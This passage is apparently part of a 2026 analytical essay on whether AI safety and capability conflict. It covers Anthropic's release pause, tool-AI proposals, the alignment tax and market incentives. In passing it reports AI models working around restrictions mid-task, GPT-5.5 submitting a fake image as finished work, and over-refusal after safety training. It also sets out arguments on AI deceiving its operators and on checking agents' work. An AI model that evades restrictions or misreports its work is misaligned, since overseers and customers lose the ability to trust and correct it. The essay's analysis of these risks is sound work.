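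On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until the company has better internal systems to flag harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The safeguards that were good enough for Fable 5 in June are apparently inadequate for the models that follow it. This fits the first section's economic model, in which safety can become harder to achieve as performance rises.

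Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although a single day's rise can have many causes. The company also still has a strong product to sell. Its latest version, Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If better filters take about two months, as they did in the spring, the pause may do little commercial harm. But Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-month pause could give a rival time to sell a better model first.

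## Can the benefits be had without the most capable systems?

Fable's filters leave a dangerous model in place and block some of its uses. Another option is never to build the most dangerous kind of system, which would preserve most of the benefits only if they come from other kinds. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they do. Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants companies to build AI as a tool for people, and governments to forbid systems that could replace people altogether.

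### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre sorts systems by three properties. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A system with all three could do whatever a person does at a computer, without help, and Aguirre believes that nobody could reliably control it. His rules become stricter as the properties combine:

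| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Siri | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, which learns games | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None in March 2025 | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm |
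| Any model above the computing limits | None in March 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. For a system with all three properties, it would have to include a figure for the probability of major harm and a good reason to believe that figure. No developer can yet provide this for a frontier model, so the requirement in the fourth row amounts to a ban. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault. Makers of weak, narrow or passive systems would remain under the ordinary rules.

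The computing limits, which serve as a backstop, are 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, about 50 times what GPT-4 needed, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to run one. Regulators could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. But Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would, in a little over four years, need only the computing used to train GPT-4, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits.

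Much of the investment described in the first section could survive such rules. Smaller models still need large numbers of chips, and companies could spend money on making them more reliable and more specialised. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the language models of GPT-4's time could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Aguirre also thinks investors in start-ups should welcome a ban, since a system that could do any job would put the start-ups out of business too. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he concludes that society "may lose surprisingly little".

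Investors might lose more than that. Aguirre himself says companies are trying to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing human labour. A company whose share price depends on that prospect would be worth less under a ban even if it kept all its customers.

The proposal is also older than the systems it would now affect. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. A regulator could reasonably find such a model strong in all three properties. In March 2025 a ban would have stopped companies from building such systems, but today it might also force them to withdraw products that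 already earn billions.

### What specialised systems have achieved

Hurricane forecasting shows what a narrow tool can do. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. That gives people an extra day to prepare. During the first part of the 2026 season, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The model has no other abilities, and human forecasters decide how to use its output.

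Such systems can also be small. AlphaFold needed about 1/100,000 as much computing power as GPT-4, so it would be legal even if Aguirre's training limit were a million times lower.

Insilico used AI built for drug discovery to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On September 9, 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). Rentosertib is evidence that specialised AI can find a promising drug, but the trial has not yet shown whether it works.

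The benefit of a more capable system also depends on which stages of the work it speeds up. Suppose a drug takes ten years, three to discover and seven to test on people. A specialised system that halves the discovery time cuts the total to eight and a half years. A far more capable general system that made discovery instantaneous would save only another year and a half. The general system would be worth much more if its drugs failed less often in trials, or if it found ways to shorten the trials.

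Narrow systems are well suited to predicting hurricanes and protein shapes because scientists have large archives of past cases and a clear measure of success, but much valuable work has neither. Aguirre acknowledges that a car needs broad knowledge of the world to drive itself reliably enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

### General models doing specialists' work

General models are now entering fields where specialised ones used to have the advantage. In November 2026 OpenAI used its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If each design succeeds or fails independently, testing 20 of them gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. Specialised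 models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so part of the general model's role was to coordinate other tools. A biologist could do that too, as Aguirre would point out, but would cost more.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do paid work on their own. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the customer's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version, and the agent succeeds if at least two of them think a reasonable customer would accept it as at least equally good.

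In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of 240. Agents delivered corrupted files, or eight-second videos when the customer had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of 240.

*AI Workers Ranked*, by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), explains that the July result came partly from a better arrangement of agents. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding customer would and sent it back until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable could spend up to $150 per project, three times the other models' limit and three-quarters of what the median project had cost. The US order that suspended Fable in June interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still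 well above the runner-up's 8.3%.

These scores suggest that much of AI's commercial value comes from generality and autonomy. One model worked in many fields, so a customer did not need to find and connect separate products. Letting the agents check and redo their own work improved the results without human supervision. Mazeika and colleagues add that general ability may keep its value as jobs change. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next, whereas a system with general cognitive skills might be able to.

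The index is a limited measure of value. It leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. The easier projects also tend to be cheaper, and the work that Manus completed in 2025 was worth only 1.2% of the total price. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its daily work. A ban on general, autonomous systems would therefore give up substantial benefits today, but probably much less than after another year of similar progress.

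### Why tools tend to become agents

Customers may turn AI tools into agents. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Only that last step differs, so a developer can often turn a tool into an agent with little effort.

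In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives an economic reason, among others, to expect developers to build AI systems that act without a person's approval. Users usually want a task done, not just advice on how to do it. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would usually be happy to be driven. The person who approves each action also becomes a bottleneck as AI improves. Suppose an AI system spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour approving its actions. Removing the approval step shortens the job by only a tenth. If the system becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and removing the approval step makes the whole job about 12 times as fast.

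Eventually the person may contribute nothing. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents learn more from the same resources, because they can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so in principle it should never be worse than a tool.

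This second argument threatens Aguirre's proposal less than it seems to. A system that chooses its training examples or plays Go against itself is acting in a technical sense, but it affects nothing outside the computer. A developer could allow this and still forbid the finished system from sending emails or moving money. The economic argument is harder to answer, and events have mostly supported it. Companies have put great effort into agents since 2025 because "it makes business sense", as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents, but expects the economic pressure to continue.

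Aguirre concedes part of this. He thinks that greatly increasing any one of his properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Under his definition, a system that users could easily turn into an agent already counts as autonomous. A highly capable chatbot that only answers questions might therefore fall under the ban, which makes the permitted range smaller than it looks.

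### Harmless tasks that need dangerous abilities

A company might instead build a very capable general system and use it only for harmless tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reject this idea in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an essay on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They had heard senior people in AI suggest a system that would only talk, and would persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. They argue that to persuade people who know its reputation and are on their guard, the system would have to predict how they might react to each sentence and plan how to reach the intended result. It could use those abilities equally well to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the proposal to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive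 blue ones.

They also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which another program checks automatically. They accept that this might be safe, but ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. In their experience, people who propose such restrictions describe the system as narrow when discussing its risks and as almost unlimited when discussing its benefits. They think usefulness and generality go together. The chess computer Deep Blue surpassed people in the 1990s with little effect on the economy, and people only began to expect a large effect after ChatGPT.

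Their argument is strong against plans to save the world with a restricted AI, which they wrote it to address, but weaker when applied to ordinary commercial uses. A hurricane forecast or a checked proof is valuable even if it doesn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. But the general public can use the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem so quickly only with elaborate safeguards, even though formalising the proof was harmless.

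Narrowness does not guarantee safety either. An expert virology system that only answered questions would be strong in just one of Aguirre's properties, yet it could help someone make a pathogen. Aguirre notes the problem and would put such a system in a stricter category. His three properties are better at identifying systems that might escape control than systems that people might misuse.

### Small steps and human approval

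Defenders of tool AI can reply that a useful system need not act alone from start to finish. Aguirre suggests assembling systems from several limited parts that exchange information in a form people can read. Together, the parts could be very capable. Each part does one step, such as searching the literature or proposing an experiment, and a person or another program checks the result before the next step begins.

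Checking each step can greatly reduce risk. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a harmful action. Without checks, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 18%. A reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful actions reduces that to about 2%. But Gwern warns that people check less carefully as they come to trust a system, and a reviewer who catches only half leaves the risk at about 9.5%.

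Approving only the finished work takes much less time. Judges for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to evaluate a project, compared with the average of 28.9 hours a professional had taken to complete one. Even with three judges per project, checking took about 2% of the professional's time. A company could require a person to approve every such project and still keep nearly all of the time it saves.

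This quick check comes too late for some dangers. The Claude models that worked around restrictions in 2026 did so during their tasks, before there was any finished work to approve. A quick look can also miss deception. In one of the index's modelling projects, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its design, which a judge could discover only by opening the three-dimensional file. Yudkowsky and Soares expect checking to become even harder when an AI designs a radically new technology, because people would struggle to tell whether the blueprints are safe.

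Human approval works best for products that people can already evaluate, such as a logo or a floor plan. Companies can require approval for these with little loss of benefit, provided that limits on the agent's access prevent harm while it works. When the work is too fast or too difficult for a person to follow, approval either removes much of the benefit or gives little protection.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

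Aguirre's remaining answer is to accept delay. He grants that cures for disease would take longer without the most capable systems and calls this "a real cost". But people who wait can still build such a system once they know how to control it, and they may not get a second chance if they build it too early.

A delayed discovery can still be made later, but income lost during the delay is never recovered. If a general system would have found a better battery in 2030 and scientists with specialised tools find it in 2036, the world gets the same battery six years late. Suppose autonomous agents would add $100 billion a year to a country's output, and tools that need human approval would add $70 billion. If the country bans the agents for ten years, it can adopt them afterwards and gain the full $100 billion a year, but it has permanently lost $300 billion. A later section weighs the lives that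 would be lost to delay against the risk. A company that waits alone may lose customers to competitors, which is why Aguirre wants limits that apply to everyone.

Aguirre assumes that people will either learn to control the most capable systems or decide together, after wide discussion, to trust them. If neither happens, the benefits that only those systems could provide are lost permanently, and nobody can say in advance how large those benefits would be.

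## Does making a model safe make it less capable?

A company that builds a highly capable general model can try to make the model itself safe by training it to refuse harmful requests and stay within its limits. The classifiers discussed earlier run alongside a model and add little to its cost. Safety training instead changes the parameters that hold the model's skills, so it could damage those skills.

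Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the earliest recorded use of the term to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. If the tax is zero, the safe version of a system is as good as the unsafe one, and nobody has a reason to release the unsafe one. If it is infinite, no amount of time or money will produce a safe version. The tax is probably somewhere in between. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes Christiano's two ways of dealing with it, which are to get developers to accept the tax, as the next section discusses, or to find methods that reduce it. In *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's outline of the field, the tax covers only what it takes to get an AI system to try to do what people want. Making the system competent and helping society cope with its effects are separate tasks that would remain even if the tax were zero.

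### Measured losses

Early results depended on model size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers gave models a prompt that cast them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On one set of tests, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar pattern for RLHF, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. RLHF caused "severe" losses of capability in small models. The two larger models improved on questions asked without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with a few. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming.

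How much capability a model loses depends on its size and on how far it is trained toward human preferences. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models forgot more of their other skills as their answers came closer to what people preferred. The best remedy it compared was simply to average the model's parameters from before and after the training.

Large losses in capability returned with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning training had raised its average score on three maths and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%. The same training had raised the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Short, fixed refusals cut harmful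 answers to 0.8% but lowered the model's average test score to below the original 40.8%. Refusals with long written reasoning lowered the score much less but left harmful answers at 30.8%. In another model, the long refusals lowered the score on a science test by eight points without making the answers any safer.

This safety training was crude and took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training did less damage when the examples resembled the model's own writing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a smaller model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With short refusals, this recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning ability, while the average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With two other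 sets of examples, it recovered about 58% and 20% of the loss. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) trained models on their own answers, using a copy of the same model with safety instructions as the teacher. This balanced safety and reasoning better than the alternatives across five model sizes, and it helped the smallest models most.

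Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to prevent the loss during training. At each step, their method calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, g<sub>s</sub>, and another that would improve reasoning, g<sub>r</sub>. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

g<sub>s</sub> − (g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub> ÷ |g<sub>r</sub>|²) g<sub>r</sub>

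A model's parameters are like a position on a map. If a safety step would move them three paces east and two south, and reasoning improves towards the north, the method keeps the eastward move and drops the southward one. This fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small, so some loss can still build up.

| Study and safety training | Parameters | Reasoning score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
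| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 32 billion | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, long refusals | 32 billion | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 7 billion | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, the same refusals rewritten | 7 billion | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The three studies used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Average capability appears almost unchanged in the last two rows, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The larger model scored higher overall only because it solved one more of 30 competition maths problems. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge exam fell from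 86.6% to 85.3%.

Needless refusals now seem to be the larger drawback. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of a set of harmless prompts, and after safety training it refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22.3%. The reasoning score in the table appears to belong to the version without this extra training, since the safety scores match, so the tiny loss of reasoning came with refusals of almost half of these prompts. The prompts are unusual because researchers chose them to resemble harmful ones. If they made up 1% of a service's traffic, the version with the extra training would refuse only about 0.2 percentage points more of all requests than the original model did.

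*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that known remedies reduce the capability models lose when they are made safer, but that a slight loss remains. Newer results are broadly consistent with this. They also support the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

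Teaching a model to refuse may barely reduce its capability because it changes little in the model. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses evidence from some models that safety training alters refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise harmful requests. These studies measured answers to questions, some of them fairly innocent, such as a request for the "f word" in Spanish, which Huang and colleagues give as an example of a harmful question. Training an agent to stop when it meets a restriction, as the Claude models failed to do in 2026, is a different task and could reduce capability more.

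### Safety that improves the product

Some researchers think the tax can be negative, meaning that a safety method makes a model more useful. Their main example is RLHF. A raw language model produces a likely continuation of a text, which often isn't what the user wants. RLHF trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The leading developers all adopted RLHF, though no law required it, because a chatbot trained without it would have struggled to compete.

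Another candidate is to reward a model for each sound step of its reasoning as well as for the right answer. Supporters point to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was more capable and also did about four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI did not say whether it had trained o1 this way, so the example is suggestive at best.

The objection to the RLHF example is that it combines training a model to be helpful with training it to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a raw model is worth 20 units to customers, helpfulness training raises that to 100, and refusal training lowers it to 98. The finished product is worth 78 units more than the raw model, but a developer that didn't care about safety would sell the version worth 100, so refusal training still reduces the product's value by 2 units. Anthropic also found this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness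 in a 2022 study, though larger models for predicting human preferences did better on both.

There is also a more basic confusion, because people use "alignment tax" for three different quantities:

- the average effect of safety work on how useful AI is;
- the extra difficulty to expect in building transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, if it has to be safe;
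- the gap in difficulty between the nearest safe design for transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one.

Suppose there are four possible designs for transformative AI, and developers who ignored safety would choose among them with these probabilities:

| Design | Years of work | Safe? | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | 50% |
| B | 6 | No | 30% |
| C | 8 | Yes | 15% |
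| D | 10 | Yes | 5% |

The nearest safe design takes three years longer than the nearest dangerous one. On average, developers who ignored safety would need 6 years, while those who happened to choose a safe design would need 8.5, so the expected extra difficulty is 2.5 years. If safety work makes today's products 10% more useful, the tax on those products is negative, but both gaps stay the same. If the extra revenue then pays for research that brings every design a year closer, the gaps still don't change, but the dangerous design A is four years away instead of five.

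Supporters of the idea accept that better products don't prove that safe transformative AI will be easier to build. They hope to find a method that makes a system both safe and so much more capable that no developer could compete without it. In the example, that would make C quicker to build than A. One proposal is to build concern for others into an AI system's own goals, which might make it both safer and better at cooperating. They call the case for this speculative. RLHF does not show that such a method exists for much more capable systems.

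### A tax that changes with capability

A safety tax that is low today may be high for more capable systems, as in the first section's economic model. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore treats the tax as a function of capability. For each level of capability, he asks how much developers must have invested in safety, as a share of their investment in capability, to avert the danger.

How the safety tax changes as a technology advances depends on the kind of problem. Some problems only need to be solved once. After engineers learn to build with fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings too, and the tax becomes small. Other problems continue for as long as the technology advances. Every new kind of computer system can be attacked in new ways, so spending on computer security never stops. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at first and a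 smaller one afterwards.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to rise to a peak and then fall. The percentages here are invented, but they show the shape he has in mind:

| Capability of AI | Safety investment needed, as a share of capability investment |
|---|---|
| Today's models | 5% |
| About human level | 10% |
| Moderately superhuman | 60% |
| Far superhuman | 15% |

A developer that always spent 20% would be safe at three of these levels and badly unprepared at the other. It could not predict this from its good record at the first two.

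His reasons for expecting a low tax early on concern only catastrophic risk. A system about as clever as a person would struggle to build its own power base or to take over a leading laboratory that was watching for such attempts. Moderately superhuman systems could do more harm, and methods for controlling them would still be new. By the time AI was far more capable than people, researchers would have long experience controlling it and might know how to build systems that need little supervision.

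Several things could move the peak, above all the use of AI to do research. If AI made safety research three times as productive, the 60% in the table would fall to 20%, and the developer in the example would be safe throughout. If AI instead made capability research three times as productive, each level of capability would cost a third as much to reach, and the safety work would cost 180% of that. Cotton-Barratt fears that capability research will be automated first because its results are easier to measure. A society that tolerated less risk would also need to spend more on safety at every level, perhaps much more, since nobody yet knows how hard the problem is.

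He is not very confident in this picture. Its most doubtful part is the fall after the peak, which assumes that developers get through the dangerous period and that later systems can judge which kinds of research are safe. But the general point does not depend on the exact curve. The models in the studies above all belong near the top of the table, so their results cannot show how high the peak is.

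### Safety settings that always cost something

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that advanced AI will always come with choices between safety and capability. He compares these choices to a dial, with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. He gives four examples:

- Testing a system before release makes it safer, but uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next system.
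- A system that waits for people to understand and approve its plans is slower than one that acts at once.
- A system with money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access can do more, including more damage if it goes wrong.
- A system that interprets laws and customs cautiously will avoid some harmful actions, and also some that would have been legal and very effective.

Anthropic changed the third of these settings in October 2026, when it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. The fourth relates to persistence, which was behind the incidents that prompted that change. An agent that looks for a way around every obstacle will finish more tasks than one that stops to ask, but it will also break more rules.

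A negative tax is compatible with all this, because the first precautions can improve a product and later ones make it worse. Suppose each week of testing costs a developer $1 million. The first week reveals faults that would have cost it $5 million, and the sixth reveals faults that would have cost it $200,000. The developer gains from the first week even if it doesn't care about anyone else's safety. In the sixth week, it pays a net $800,000 for whatever protection the testing gives other people. Companies will adopt the profitable precautions anyway, so the disputed ones are usually those with a positive tax.

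Byrnes objects to dismissing a safety method merely because it has such a dial, since every method has one. He would reject a method if the safe system could never do some things that an unsafe one could, however much was spent on it, and was also too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, he would ask how high the tax is and try to lower it. One reader replied that the lowest tax is not always the best, because a dial that outsiders can inspect is easier to regulate. Byrnes agreed that this matters but said low taxes matter too, since far more people will evade a tax of 80% than one of 0.1%.

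### Can partial safety make failure worse?

The tax and dial comparisons both assume that more safety work makes people safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would then fall from a height that could kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

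Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

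The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous later.

Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and by then a brief lapse could be devastating.

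An example shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose an AI system without a precaution is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the precaution, any failure comes later, when the system is more powerful, and kills 100,000. If failure is still certain, the precaution leads to 90,000 more deaths. If the precaution might prevent failure altogether, it saves lives on average only if its chance of doing so is above 90%. The philosophers' argument can therefore hold even if failure isn't certain, but only if failure remains fairly likely and becomes much worse with delay.

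One objection to the second premise is that people can limit the damage, just as a net lets a climber fall from higher up without being hurt more. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could contain a very powerful system, and warn that damage is often harder to undo than to cause. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the damage from them, like handles on a rock face that help the climber up and give her something to grab when she slips. Limits on an agent's access seem to do both, since they block some harmful actions and reduce the harm from the rest.

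A more serious weakness is the focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it themselves with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. In the same way, a precaution that prevents many small AI disasters could be worthwhile even if it makes the first one larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such cases need a broader calculation, but answer that preventing small disasters might make AI look safe, attract more funding and bring the worst disaster forward.

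That answer doesn't require failure to be certain, and a related problem makes it more plausible. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. The valley exists because most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and bring society as a whole $20 billion in benefits, while a catastrophe would cost the company $50 billion and society $1 trillion. The company gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%.

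At a 30% chance, the company keeps the system in the laboratory and nobody is harmed. If safety researchers cut the chance to 10%, the company releases it, and society can expect to lose $80 billion overall. If they cut it further to 1%, society could expect to gain $10 billion. A law that forbade release above 2% would also prevent the loss, if regulators could measure the risk that precisely. Safeguards make releases possible, as they did when Anthropic put Fable on sale two months after withholding Mythos, but that alone does not show that Fable was in the valley.

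## Will competing companies pay for safety?

Most precautions cost a company at least a little money, and the fourth premise of the compatibility argument is that the companies investing in AI will pay. They already pay for a good deal of safety because their customers want it. A bank will stop using an agent that leaks account numbers, so the agent's developer has a reason to prevent leaks even if it isn't worried about extinction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the commercial case at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company with a good safety record may also find it easier to hire, and it has fewer accidents to pay for in court.

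### Safety as a selling point

How much these rewards encourage safety depends on who bears the losses from an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency might use the model to answer customers' questions, and the model might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses goodwill or pays a penalty, while the provider bears none of the loss directly.

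The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Apart from the fee, each unit it sells costs it

a + b ÷ n<sup>β</sup>

where n is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. If β is 0.5, a business needs four times as much data to halve the penalty.

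Competition increases spending on safety. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand, partly by taking customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain to the business but not to the industry as a whole, so each business spends more on safety than they would choose as a group. For example, if five businesses sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profits.

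Adding competitors does not always make products safer, however. Each new competitor also reduces the others' profits, so they have less to protect by spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, total safety investment can therefore fall as competition increases.

The provider may spend too little on safety even by the industry's own standards. Suppose better safety training would cost it $30 million and save each of five customers $10 million. If the provider can recover only half of that $50 million in higher fees, it would lose $5 million on the training, so it doesn't do it. As a group, the customers would gladly pay the remaining $5 million, but each negotiates its fee separately. The problem is worse when the provider charges mainly by usage, as Anthropic does, because such fees discourage use and leave the provider with less of the gain than a flat subscription would.

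In the model, a legal minimum standard raises safety spending, although a very strict one can make adopting AI unprofitable. Tsoy applies the model only to frequent, lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. This limit is sensible because a travel agency can use past complaints to estimate what bad advice costs it, but has no such record for a catastrophe. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful. The model supports the fourth premise for ordinary faults, where the business that prevents them keeps much of the benefit.

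### The race to the top

Amodei expects his race to the top to spread costlier precautions too, and his main evidence comes from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turn down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. He concedes that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, and that leading, which gives a company the most influence, speeds up the whole field.

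Safety frameworks are the best public evidence for his view. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks from its models. It was the first such framework from any company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the policy probably helped prompt the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Imitation is hard to prove because governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and many companies promised to write one under the Seoul commitments, an international agreement on AI safety.

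Writing a framework is inexpensive, but a company that pauses because of one could lose its lead. The LessWrong essay predicted that Anthropic would not in practice pause until it had sufficient safeguards. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that a 2026 revision dropped this promise for cases where Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors.

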